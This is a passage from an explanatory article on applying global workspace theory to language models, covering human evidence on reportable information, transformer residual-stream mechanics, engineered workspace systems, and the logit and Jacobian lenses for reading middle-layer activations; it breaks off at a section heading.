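# Global workspace accounts of what a language model can report

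## Reportability, access and global workspace theory

Global workspace theory tries to explain why people can describe some of the information in their brains and not the rest. According to the theory, the brain is mostly a collection of specialised processes running in parallel. People can talk about a piece of information once a small shared store has broadcast it to many of those processes at once, including the ones that produce speech. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later turned it into a hypothesis about neurons. In 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied it to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

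People can tell whether a sound came from the left or the right. The brain works this out partly from the tiny difference between the sound's arrival times at the two ears, but people cannot say what that difference was. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, pair this example with one from grammar, where speakers notice that a sentence is ungrammatical but cannot describe the processing behind that judgment. The brain uses the information in both cases, so use alone is not enough to make information describable.

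### Four properties of information

A system represents information when some part of its current state varies with that information. For example, neurons in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, respond to details of some striped patterns that viewers never consciously see. A system uses information when the information affects what the system does. A listener who turns toward a noise, for instance, is using the difference between the times the sound reaches each ear. Information is reportable if the system could put it into words when asked. Most people could say at any moment how their collar feels against their neck, so that information is reportable even when they aren't reporting it.

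Words are an imperfect guide to which of these properties a piece of information has. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have a condition called blindsight. If an experimenter flashes a vertical line in the blind part of the visual field and asks what the patient saw, the patient answers "nothing". When pressed to guess between vertical and horizontal, the patient reliably says "vertical". In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) does not count this as access to the information, because the patient cannot reason from it or act on it without prompting. The opposite failure occurs in people whose two brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. When the right hemisphere causes an action, the speaking left hemisphere may confabulate, giving a plausible, sincere-sounding explanation that does not match the process behind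 the action.

### How information enters the workspace

Baars (2002), in *The conscious access hypothesis*, traces the idea of a shared store to artificial intelligence research in the tradition of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose co-workers showed that specialised programs sharing a common workspace could solve problems that none could solve alone. Baars connected the workspace with consciousness, which nobody in that tradition had done, in a 1988 book. A University at Buffalo course page, *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), reproduces the central passages, in which he compares the workspace to a classroom blackboard and to a television station. Unconscious specialists compete or cooperate for access, and those that gain it broadcast to every other specialist able to understand the message. No central executive assigns the work, and different specialists take the lead for different jobs.

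Competition matters because the workspace has limited capacity. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) restates Baars's model so that only one coalition of processors at a time can send its outputs to the workspace, which passes them to all the other processors.

In the neuronal version, neurons with long-range connections carry out the broadcast. They are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, but many areas contain them, so the broadcast has no single location in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache argued in 2001 that at least five kinds of system must take part: perception, action, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. The set of neurons that makes up the workspace changes from moment to moment as circuits join and drop out.

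When a word flashes on a screen, neurons in the visual system respond, and their activity travels forward to other circuits, which may process the word's meaning and even prepare a movement. If the flash is very short, this activity dies away. If the flash lasts somewhat longer, workspace neurons begin to send back signals that amplify the visual response, and the stronger visual response keeps the workspace neurons active. Dehaene and Naccache estimate that this loop takes at least about 100 milliseconds to form. The theory therefore needs two thresholds, one for a stimulus to cause any distinctive activity and a higher one for it to become conscious. A stimulus that passes only the first is processed subliminally.

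Dehaene and Changeux found the same two-step pattern in a computer simulation, reported in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (2005). Every stimulus produced a brief pulse in the two simulated areas nearest the input, and stimuli longer than a certain duration also set off a lasting exchange of activity with the higher areas. They called this sudden jump in activity "ignition". The ignited neurons all represent one coherent object and inhibit neurons that represent competing objects. The neuronal theory therefore implies that information should enter the workspace all at once or not at all, a commitment that Baars's blackboard model did not have.

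### Speech as one consumer among many

As an argument, the claim about reportability runs as follows.

1. Specialised processors do most of the brain's work, and each passes its results along established routes to particular other processors.
2. The workspace makes its current contents available to all the processors connected to it.
3. The processors that produce speech are among them.
4. Speech can describe only what reaches those processors, and no route other than the workspace brings them information of every kind.
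5. So people can report information that is in the workspace, or that a question can draw into it, and no other information.

The same reasoning applies to memory and planning as to speech, so workspace theorists treat reportability as a sign of global availability, meaning that many different processes can use the information. This inference is reliable only to the extent that speech has no general source of information other than the workspace. If one process had its own direct connection to speech, a system could report that process's results without being able to plan with them or remember them.

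Blindsight may involve such a line. Block discusses an explanation, which he calls highly speculative, based on a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter. In this explanation, brain damage cuts a visual module off from the central system for reasoning and control, but a direct connection from the module to the response system survives and influences the patient's guess. If so, that connection conveys only limited information. It helps patients choose between a few options that the experimenter supplies, but they do not volunteer descriptions of what is in the blind field.

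Dehaene and Naccache's 2001 paper also describes which information should stay permanently outside awareness. People can become aware of information only if neurons represent it actively, in their firing, and those neurons have connections to and from the workspace. Circuits that regulate blood pressure may lack these connections, since introspection cannot reveal what they are doing. The firing requirement excludes information that exists only in latent form, in the pattern of the brain's connections or in stored memory traces. On this account, people are aware of the outputs of their mental processes but never of how those processes work.

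People can report the steps of a mental process only when it is slow, serial and deliberate. Someone multiplying 32 by 47 can list the steps because each goal and intermediate result was an active representation during the calculation. But they can't report how they got 14 from 2 times 7.

### Access, experience and self-monitoring

Access consciousness, Block's term, is the standard name for what the workspace provides. A state is access-conscious if its content is "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action and for the rational control of speech. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, reads "poised" as naming a particular kind of disposition, so a state can be poised even if its content is never used. Access consciousness therefore corresponds to reportable information, whether or not anyone reports it. Block gave speech the least weight of the three conditions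 to avoid ruling out chimpanzees, but granted that it is often the best practical guide.

Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Block argued that either phenomenal or access consciousness can occur without the other, at least in principle. A hypothetical blindsight patient who learned to guess without being prompted would have access without experience if they came to know about a line in the blind field but had no visual experience of it. In another example, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

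Workspace theorists reject the gap between access and experience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, hold that being conscious of something is its entry into the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They connect this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "fame in the brain". Fame consists in having wide effects, and a content is likewise conscious because of its wide influence across the brain, with no further inner quality or inner audience needed. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of how researchers test theories of consciousness, are wary of Block's strong dichotomy for a different reason. They argue that no measurement could establish a kind of consciousness separate from access. They also warn against criticising theories of access for failing to explain experience. The question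 of what a system can report is about access, so it has an answer whichever side is right about experience.

Access covers two abilities, which Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) call C1 and C2 in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* C1 is the selection of information for global broadcasting, which makes it flexibly available for computation and report. C2 is self-monitoring, in which a system tracks its own computations and so gets a sense of certainty or error. A person who can repeat a street sign they have read, remember it or use it to plan a route shows C1, while doubting whether they read it correctly requires C2. The distinction matters for reports about oneself, because a system may be able to report some content without having any information about how it got that content.

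### The evidence in people

Experiments leave little doubt that the brain extensively processes information people cannot report. In one set of studies that Dehaene and Naccache describe, people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Another number appeared just before it, too briefly and too closely surrounded by other images for anyone to see. The hidden number sped up the response, especially when it was close in value to the visible one. It also activated the motor cortex, following a rule about which hand to use that the participants had learned only minutes before. Brain damage can also cause neglect, in which patients fail to notice things on their left. These patients deny seeing a picture on that side, but it helps them recognise a related word as much as a picture on the right does.

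The effects of unreportable information are also limited, roughly as the theory predicts. The effect of a hidden stimulus fades within a few hundred milliseconds, and people cannot use the stimulus to change strategy. In a 1995 experiment that Dehaene and Naccache cite, Merikle and colleagues showed people the word GREEN or RED before a coloured target. The word mismatched the target's colour on 75 per cent of trials. People who could see the word learned to expect the opposite colour and became faster on mismatched trials. When the experimenters masked the word, it slowed people on mismatched trials, as such words ordinarily do, and nobody exploited the pattern. The hidden word therefore reached some processes but not the ones that plan, as expected if it was not globally available.

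The evidence for ignition comes from stimuli at the edge of visibility. Dehaene and Naccache wrote in 2026 that a stimulus crossing into awareness sets off ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying rise in activity at about 250 milliseconds, spread across the prefrontal cortex and many connected circuits. At threshold, the same stimulus produces either a large response or a small one, with few in between. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard and colleagues (2009) looked for this spread using electrodes inside patients' brains. Robinson (2009), summarizing the study in *Exploring the “Global Workspace” of Consciousness*, wrote that conscious visual information travelled rapidly and widely across the brain and nonconscious information did not.

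In most such experiments, researchers sort the trials by asking participants what they saw, so a trial with awareness is usually also one on which the person decided, remembered and answered. The late brain activity might reflect any of these processes. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige consider it established that some frontal activity follows the report rather than the percept. For the same reason, researchers still dispute the P3b, a late electrical wave that has long been a popular marker of conscious access. A broadcast should happen whenever information becomes available for report, even if the person stays silent, so activity that appears only when someone has to answer reflects the act of answering.

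*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, April 2025) is the largest attempt to get round the problem and to test the theory against a rival. The rival, integrated information theory, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and its proponents locate that network mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on what would count against each theory. They then recorded brain activity in 256 people using brain scanning, magnetic sensors outside the head, and electrodes inside it. Participants watched clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and responded only to occasional targets. Most pictures required no report, and in each block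 half were irrelevant to the task.

Workspace theorists had predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry the content of what people saw, and the results partly supported this. Ferrante and colleagues used recordings from electrodes inside the head to tell faces from objects, with about 70 per cent accuracy from prefrontal activity and more than 95 per cent from the back of the brain. This worked regardless of the task. They found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object it was. They could tell from prefrontal activity whether a face looked left, right or ahead only in the magnetic recordings, with 35 per cent accuracy compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and that signal may have leaked from elsewhere.

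The theorists had also predicted a burst of prefrontal ignition when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, since both events change what a person is conscious of. Many electrodes responded when the picture appeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both predicted responses. The same analysis did find paired responses in visual areas, so an insensitive method is unlikely to explain their absence in prefrontal cortex.

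The results also went against integrated information theory, which predicted sustained, synchronised activity within the back of the cortex for as long as a picture stayed in view. Some electrodes there did follow the picture's duration, but the lasting synchrony did not appear. Ferrante and colleagues had only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, so the missing synchrony is somewhat weaker evidence against the theory. Their agreed measure of synchrony did not support the workspace theory either, but a different measure, which they tried afterwards, found brief links between prefrontal and object- or face-selective areas at about the time the theory requires.

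The failure to find face orientation in prefrontal activity is awkward for the neuronal theory's account of reportability. A viewer who has just looked at a face for a second can normally say which way it was turned, and on this theory the prefrontal cortex should have helped to broadcast that information. Ferrante and colleagues raise the possibility that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only categories and other abstract content. The orientation may also have been represented in single neurons, which they did not record. Every picture was easy to see, so the study does not challenge earlier findings about the contrast between seen and unseen stimuli. It also tested where and when the broadcast should occur in a human brain. Ferrante and colleagues point out that theorists could revise those biological claims and keep the theory's computational core, which is the part that anyone applying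 the theory to a machine has to use.

Tests of this kind are rare. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites one review that counted over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness and another that found that only 7 per cent of experiments tested more than one theory at a time. A follow-up to the 2025 study is under way in monkeys and mice, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out its protocol.

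### Weights, activations and learned tendencies

Language models have a similar distinction between connections and activity. A model's weights are the fixed numbers set by training, and its activations are the temporary values it computes while processing a particular text. Training stores learned tendencies, such as a habit of agreeing with the user, in the weights. A tendency affects the activations wherever it operates, much as the brain's wiring for grammar affects which sentences sound right to a speaker. If Dehaene and Naccache's rule for brains also applies to language models, storing a tendency in the weights is not enough to let the model report it, and some activation would have to represent the tendency itself. Whether the rule applies depends on whether anything in a transformer, the design behind current language models, performs the function of broadcasting.

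## Whether the residual stream and attention broadcast information

The best candidate for a broadcasting system in a transformer is the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the picture of the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and layers have no other way to pass information to one another. The paper's detailed experiments covered only small transformers with one or two layers, but the picture fits large models too, because their layers also add their outputs to the stream.

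A shared channel sounds a lot like Baars's blackboard. How similar they are depends on which components can read which messages and whether anything limits what can be written to the channel.

### How a transformer produces a word

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position in the text, and a lookup table turns the token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each position has its own residual stream, which starts as the vector for the token at that position.

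The vector then goes through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 of them. Each layer has two stages. First, a set of attention heads brings in information from earlier positions, and then an MLP block transforms the vector at each position without looking at the others. Both stages add their results to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling, if $x_t$ is the vector that enters a layer at position $t$, the layer computes

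$$y_t = x_t + \sum_h a_h(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

$$x_t^{\text{next}} = y_t + m(y_t)$$

where $a_h$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $m$ is the output of the MLP block. The stream at any layer is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all the components so far.

An attention head computes its output in a few steps. It compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each position up to and including the current one, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then multiplies each of those vectors by a matrix $W_V$, averages the products using the weights, and multiplies the average by another matrix $W_O$:

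$$a_h = W_O \sum_{j \le t} A_{tj} W_V x_j$$

The weights $A_{tj}$ determine which positions the head reads from. The two matrices determine which information it reads there and how it writes that information into the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate, so a head can attend to the right word and still copy only one fact about it, such as its grammatical number.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, the software running the model picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. A transformer needs its layers to learn anything more sophisticated than which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", because without them it would go straight from the lookup table to the scores.

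### Which components can read what

Information can travel up through the layers at one position, or forward along the text to later positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) calls these the transformer's two time dimensions. Suppose the MLP block in layer 20 of a 50-layer model adds a vector to the residual stream at position 7. Other components can access that vector as follows.

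| Component | Access to the vector |
|---|---|
| MLP block in layer 21, position 7 | Direct |
| Attention head in layer 21, position 12 | Direct, by looking back at position 7 |
| MLP block in layer 21, position 12 | Only if an attention head has copied the information to position 12 |
| Any component in layer 10, position 12 | Only through words that the model has output in the meantime |
| Any component at position 5 | None |

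In the fourth row, an attention head in layer 10 at position 12 cannot read what layer 20 computed at position 7, even though position 12 comes later in the text. The head reads the streams as they enter layer 10, before layer 20 has added anything. If the model works out something useful in layer 20, the early layers at later positions cannot use it.

Earlier layers can use information computed in later layers only if the model outputs a token that depends on it. That token is fed back in at the first layer, so every layer can use it. But this route carries little information, because choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector that produced the choice contains thousands of numbers. A model that writes out its working before answering uses this route repeatedly.

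In the brain, workspace neurons send signals straight back to the circuits that supplied the information. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article about the Anthropic work, notes that a transformer has no recurrent broadcast of this kind within a single pass through its layers.

Some things never enter the stream, most importantly the weights. They act on the vectors in the stream, but no component copies them into it. If a model's weights make it produce "Paris" when the text mentions the capital of France, the stream will at some point contain a representation of Paris, but not the matrix that put it there.

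Many intermediate values also never enter the residual stream. An attention head uses its weights $A_{tj}$ to blend information from different positions, but it adds only the blend to the stream. Later layers get the information without a record of which positions it came from or why the head weighted them as it did. An MLP block computes values for thousands of internal neurons but adds only their combined output. Because the stream is a sum, nothing in it is labelled with the component that contributed it. A later component might be able to reconstruct some of this from its effects, but only if training happened to produce one that does. A model can describe one of its own computations from the inside only if some component writes a representation of that computation into the stream.

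### Being in the stream and being taken up

Being in the stream is still not enough. A small made-up example makes the reason clear.

Suppose the residual stream at the last word of an angry complaint in Spanish has only four numbers. It starts as (1, 0, 0, 0), where the 1 identifies the word. Writer A responds to the language of the text and adds (0, 3, 0, 0), which stands for Spanish. Writer B responds to tone and adds (0, 0, 2, 2), which stands for anger. The stream is now (1, 3, 2, 2).

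Three components in later layers read the stream. Each multiplies the four numbers by its own four weights and adds up the results.

| Reader | Weights | Result | What affects the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | Language |
| Reader 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 3 + 2 = 5 | Language and anger |
| Reader 3 | (1, 0, 1, −1) | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 | The word, but not language or anger |

Reader 1 doesn't respond to the anger because its weights for the last two numbers are zero. Reader 3 has non-zero weights for both of the numbers that Writer B changed, but the two contributions cancel out, so Reader 3 would still get 1 even if Writer B doubled its output to (0, 0, 4, 4). The anger is in the stream that all three readers read from, but only Reader 2 responds to it.

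Suppose that Reader 2 helps to choose a soothing reply, while Reader 3 produces the description when someone asks the model to describe the customer. Information about the customer's anger would then affect the reply, but it could not appear in the description unless another component first rewrote it in a form that Reader 3 can read. This would be a small-scale version of the direct line that may explain blindsight.

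Elhage and colleagues measure these connections by multiplying the output weights of an earlier layer by the input weights of a later one. They call the product the "virtual weights" between the two layers. In the example, Writer B's connection to Reader 2 has strength 2, and its connections to the other readers have strength zero. The calculation works across any number of layers because whatever a component adds stays in the stream until another component cancels it.

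Some components seem to erase information from the stream. If a later component added (0, −3, 0, 0) to the toy stream, the components after it could no longer read that the text is in Spanish. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in real models, where some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, as expected if they free space by removing information.

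Real models also have private channels like the one between Writer B and Reader 2. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that the models write certain features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers then read. One of these channels, in GPT-2, had just three dimensions. The mechanism that used it stopped the model from picking certain items in the text, and also operated in many other tasks that involve retrieving something from context. So even when every later layer could read a message, it can be that only a few do in practice.

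The architecture therefore determines whether the residual stream could deliver a piece of information to many processes. Gurnee and colleagues later measured whether it does, which depends on the trained weights.

### If everything is broadcast, nothing is selected

A global workspace has to select information as well as share it. The residual stream meets the sharing requirement reasonably well. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes attention heads as compressing information into parts of the stream that are "globally available" to later layers, though only within a single forward pass.

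The problem with treating the residual stream as a global workspace is that nothing selects what enters it. Every attention head and MLP block adds its output to the stream at every position. If everything in the stream were in the workspace, the workspace would include the model's running count of the characters in a line as well as its conclusions about the topic. The theory would then predict that the model could report everything in the stream, and would no longer explain why only some information is reportable.

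One reply is that space in the stream is scarce. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one, and the stream has to carry their output to just as many neurons above. Elhage and colleagues conclude that demand for space must be very high. But this scarcity makes messages overlap; it doesn't select one and exclude the rest. The stream is also the same width at every layer, so information never has to pass through a narrower point.

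Attention looks more like selection, because a head's weights add up to one, which makes positions compete for influence over that head. But this competition happens separately in each head. One head may take most of its information from the subject of the sentence and another from the last comma, and neither selection determines what information the rest of the model uses.

*Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023) suggests that brains may need a selective clearing house only because their limited systems would otherwise be overloaded. A machine with much greater capacity might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without a special workspace. This is a fair point about consciousness, which was Chalmers's topic, but it is a poor defence of the residual stream as a broadcast mechanism. A system in which everything is available to everything should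 have no unreportable information, and the toy example shows that a transformer can have plenty.

### Verdicts on the architecture, 2023 to January 2026

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues set out the most influential checklist in 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report in *A Case for AI Consciousness* that it requires a system to have specialised modules that can work in parallel, a limited-capacity workspace that creates a bottleneck, and broadcast from the workspace to all the modules. The system's attention must also depend on its current state, so that it can use the workspace to call on one module after another during a complex task.

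A transformer arguably meets several of these criteria if the heads and MLP blocks are the modules and the stream is the workspace. Butlin, Long and colleagues thought the case was weak, both because the bottleneck is missing and because the modules are hard to define. If a module is a component in a single layer, it can't receive anything back from the workspace during the same pass, because its output goes only to later components. If a module spans many layers, the stream between those layers is part of the module, which leaves no separate workspace. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the main objections, that the stream as a whole is no clear bottleneck and sends nothing back to the modules.

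Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider parts of the checklist too strict. They argue that the workspace need not be small, because a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would surely not lose consciousness. They also imagine adding a module that can send information to the workspace but gets none back, and conclude that the broadcast has to reach only "sufficiently many" modules. They are writing about experience, but they take it to be uncontroversial that a system meeting their conditions would have access consciousness.

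They did keep the requirement that representations compete for entry, which a bare transformer has difficulty meeting. Their own candidates were language agents, programs that use a language model to reason and store the results as text. A well-known example is the set of simulated characters that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a virtual town called Smallville. Each character had a "memory stream", a text file of observations, beliefs, desires and plans. When a character had to act, a retrieval function ranked the entries by recency, importance and relevance, and passed the top ones to the language model.

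Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concluded that these agents fell short for much the same reason as the residual stream does: everything entered the memory stream, so items didn't have to compete for a place. They proposed a simple remedy in which separate modules would handle perception, beliefs, and desires and plans. A "competition function" would periodically choose, say, 50 items to enter a central workspace, made up of the 10 most salient perceptions and the 40 highest-ranked beliefs, desires and plans.

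This would probably be a workspace of some kind, but one made of sentences. It can contain only what the language model has already put into words, so it can't explain which of the model's activations were available to be put into words. That explanation has to come from the model's internals.

The January 2026 preprint *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* scored models and agents on six markers. It gave the same ratings to the underlying models of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families.

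| Marker | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shared state that many processes write to and read from | Partial | Components share the residual stream |
| Independent producers and consumers of information | Partial | Heads and sublayers work in parallel |
| Coordinated selection of what enters | Partial | Attention favours some content but doesn't suppress the rest |
| Limited capacity | Weak | No rule restricts the number of items |
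| Persistence with controlled updating | Absent | Nothing carries over beyond the current episode |
| Goals that guide selection and action | Absent | The model has no goal state apart from its prompt |

The preprint attached low confidence to the three "partial" ratings, which are inferred from published descriptions of the architecture. For three of the four families, much of the architecture is secret. The "absent" rating for persistence also depends heavily on where one draws the boundary. Within a single text, attention gives later positions access to vectors from every earlier position, which is a sort of persistence, though with little control over what to keep.

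Adding tools and memory to a model improved some ratings, such as persistence, which rose to "partial" for GPT and Claude. Systems designed around the theory scored much higher. One of them, CogniPair, which coordinates modules for emotion, memory, planning and other functions, was rated "strong" on all six markers. So was Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal, which they had described but not built. The preprint's definition of "strong" requires passing tests of robustness, which an unbuilt system can't have done, so the top scores mostly measure how closely a system's description matches the theory. The preprint does include the caveat that all five of these systems were designed from the start to fit the theory.

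### Systems with a workspace built in

Engineers have also built workspaces directly into neural networks, without using text. These systems show what a transformer would look like if someone had designed it to satisfy global workspace theory.

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, started from the way positions in a transformer communicate. In ordinary attention every position can look at every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length of the text. They replaced these private exchanges with a small set of shared memory slots. Each position acts as a specialist, and at each layer the specialists first compete to write to the slots:

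$$M \leftarrow \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $M$ is the content of the slots. The queries $Q$ come from what the slots already contain, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the specialists, and $d$ is the length of a key. The current contents of the workspace therefore influence what enters next. In a stricter version, only the $k$ specialists with the highest scores can write to the slots. After the writing step, every specialist reads from the slots and adds the result to its own state.

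That last step looks just like an ordinary update to the residual stream, but the information must first pass through a small number of slots. Goyal and colleagues kept the number of slots practically constant as the number of specialists grew, and compared this limit with human working memory, which they put at fewer than ten items. They illustrated the benefit with a driving example, in which a specialist that detects a child in the road can put an alert in the workspace. The alert can override the specialists that normally steer the car, including ones with no direct connection to the detector.

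VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, proposed another route, in which separately trained networks share information by translating it into a common code. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a small system along these lines that does addition by counting. It has an input module that takes in a digit, an increment module that adds one, and an output module that gives the answer. A router opens and closes gates between these modules and the workspace. At each step the workspace contains

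$$w(t) = g_{\text{in}}(t)\,I(t) + g_{\text{inc}}(t)\,N(t) + g_{\text{out}}(t)\,U(t)$$

where $I$, $N$ and $U$ are the contributions of the input, increment and output modules in the workspace's code, and the three gates $g$ add up to one. To add 9 to 0, the router opens the input gate, then the increment gate nine times, then the output gate. The answer is the last digit of the sum, so 7 plus 5 gives 2.

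With hand-built modules, the system got every sum right. A version that read images of handwritten digits and learned its increment module from scratch got 90 per cent right. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen also trained the system on some numbers and tested it on others, and it beat a small transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, in every condition except one. They credit the workspace architecture, but they used the version with hand-built modules for that comparison. Their system was therefore given the operation of adding one, while the other two networks had to learn arithmetic from scratch. The result shows that a workspace can chain operations it already has, but it is weaker evidence that a workspace makes a network better at learning.

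In the version with images, the router often kept incrementing after it had given the answer, which filled the workspace with meaningless content. This did no harm because the output gate was closed. So even in a purpose-built workspace, a process can be connected to the shared store and take nothing from it. The gates control which processes read as well as which write, so the system lacks the theory's automatic broadcast to all processes. Other engineered systems lack different parts of the theory. *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023) has a shared store but no competition, because it had only two types of input and didn't need any.

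The designers of these systems decided in advance where selection would happen. Nobody did that for a standard transformer, and Dehaene and Naccache agree in their 2026 commentary on the Anthropic experiments that its initial architecture has no separation between modules and a workspace. Training could still create one. The architecture allows a trained model to write most of its information in forms that only a few later components read, and a small part in a form that very many of them read. That small part would be a much better candidate for a workspace than the whole stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, both treat the findings of Gurnee and colleagues as evidence of such a part, with the limited capacity that the stream as a whole lacks. Examining the architecture alone could not have revealed it,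 because before training the directions that will be widely read look the same as those that will be ignored.

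## Finding the representations a model is ready to report

To test whether part of the residual stream works as a workspace, researchers first need a way to find that part. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, starts from the idea that the representation of reportable information should make particular words more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues built a tool that finds activations with this effect, then tested whether a model's reports depend on them. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's chat models.

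### The logit lens

In 2020, a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, a way to inspect a model's middle layers that takes little compute. It applies the output matrix $W_U$, which normally scores the tokens after the last layer, directly to the vector at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between.

*J-Space* tries this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

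The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a concept with the same pattern of numbers as the last layer. This is roughly true near the end of the model, where little processing remains, but false in earlier layers. In some models it is hardly true anywhere. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites work in which the logit lens failed completely on BLOOM and OPT, two older open models.

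### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces this assumption with a measurement of what an activation does to the model's later output. For each layer $\ell$, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a text and choose a position $t$. The activation there is $h_{\ell,t}$.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in $h_{\ell,t}$ would change each number in the final vector, both at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian.
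3. Average the Jacobians over all the positions in the text, and over 1,000 texts similar to the ones used in training.
4. To read any activation, multiply it by the averaged matrix and then by the output matrix.

The calculus that developers use to train neural networks gives all the rates directly, so nobody has to make the tiny changes in step 2 one by one. The method is "first-order", meaning that it assumes doubling a change doubles its effect. This is accurate for very small changes but becomes less accurate as the changes get larger.

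Steps 2 and 3 produce the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. Step 4 is then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the same formula without $J_\ell$. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added meaningless words to the results.

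The averaging in step 3 separates words the model could say from words it is about to say. Suppose the model is working out how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Strengthening its representation of a spider makes "eight" more likely in that text. The same change might make "bite" more likely in a text about household pests, or "Marvel" in a film review. Each of these effects occurs in one kind of text, so it shrinks in the average. The model also becomes more likely to mention a spider across the texts, and that effect remains.

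### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the vocabulary has only three words: "spider", "eight" and "the". The output matrix has one row for each word:

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

While the model processes the question about legs, its activation at a middle layer is $h = (-2, 1)$. The logit lens multiplies $W_U$ by $h$, which gives scores of −2, 1 and 2, so "the" ranks first.

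To build a J-lens for this layer, suppose there are four texts. Three of them go on to name the animal, and the fourth asks how many legs it has. Their Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{name}} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{legs}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the average is

$$J = \frac{3J_{\text{name}} + J_{\text{legs}}}{4} = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

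Multiplying the activation by this matrix gives $Jh = (9, 1)$. Without the rescaling and the softmax, the three methods score the same activation as follows.

| Word | Logit lens | Jacobian from the legs question only | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | −2 | 0 | 9 |
| eight | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| the | 2 | 0 | −9 |

The model is about to answer "eight", and the Jacobian from the legs question alone ranks "eight" first. The average gives that question only a quarter of the weight, and it ranks "spider" first. The logit lens misses "spider" because this layer represents spiders with a negative first number and a positive second one, whereas the final layer uses a positive first number.

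On the real Gemma model, the J-lens's top word was "spiders" from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar.

### Why later words matter

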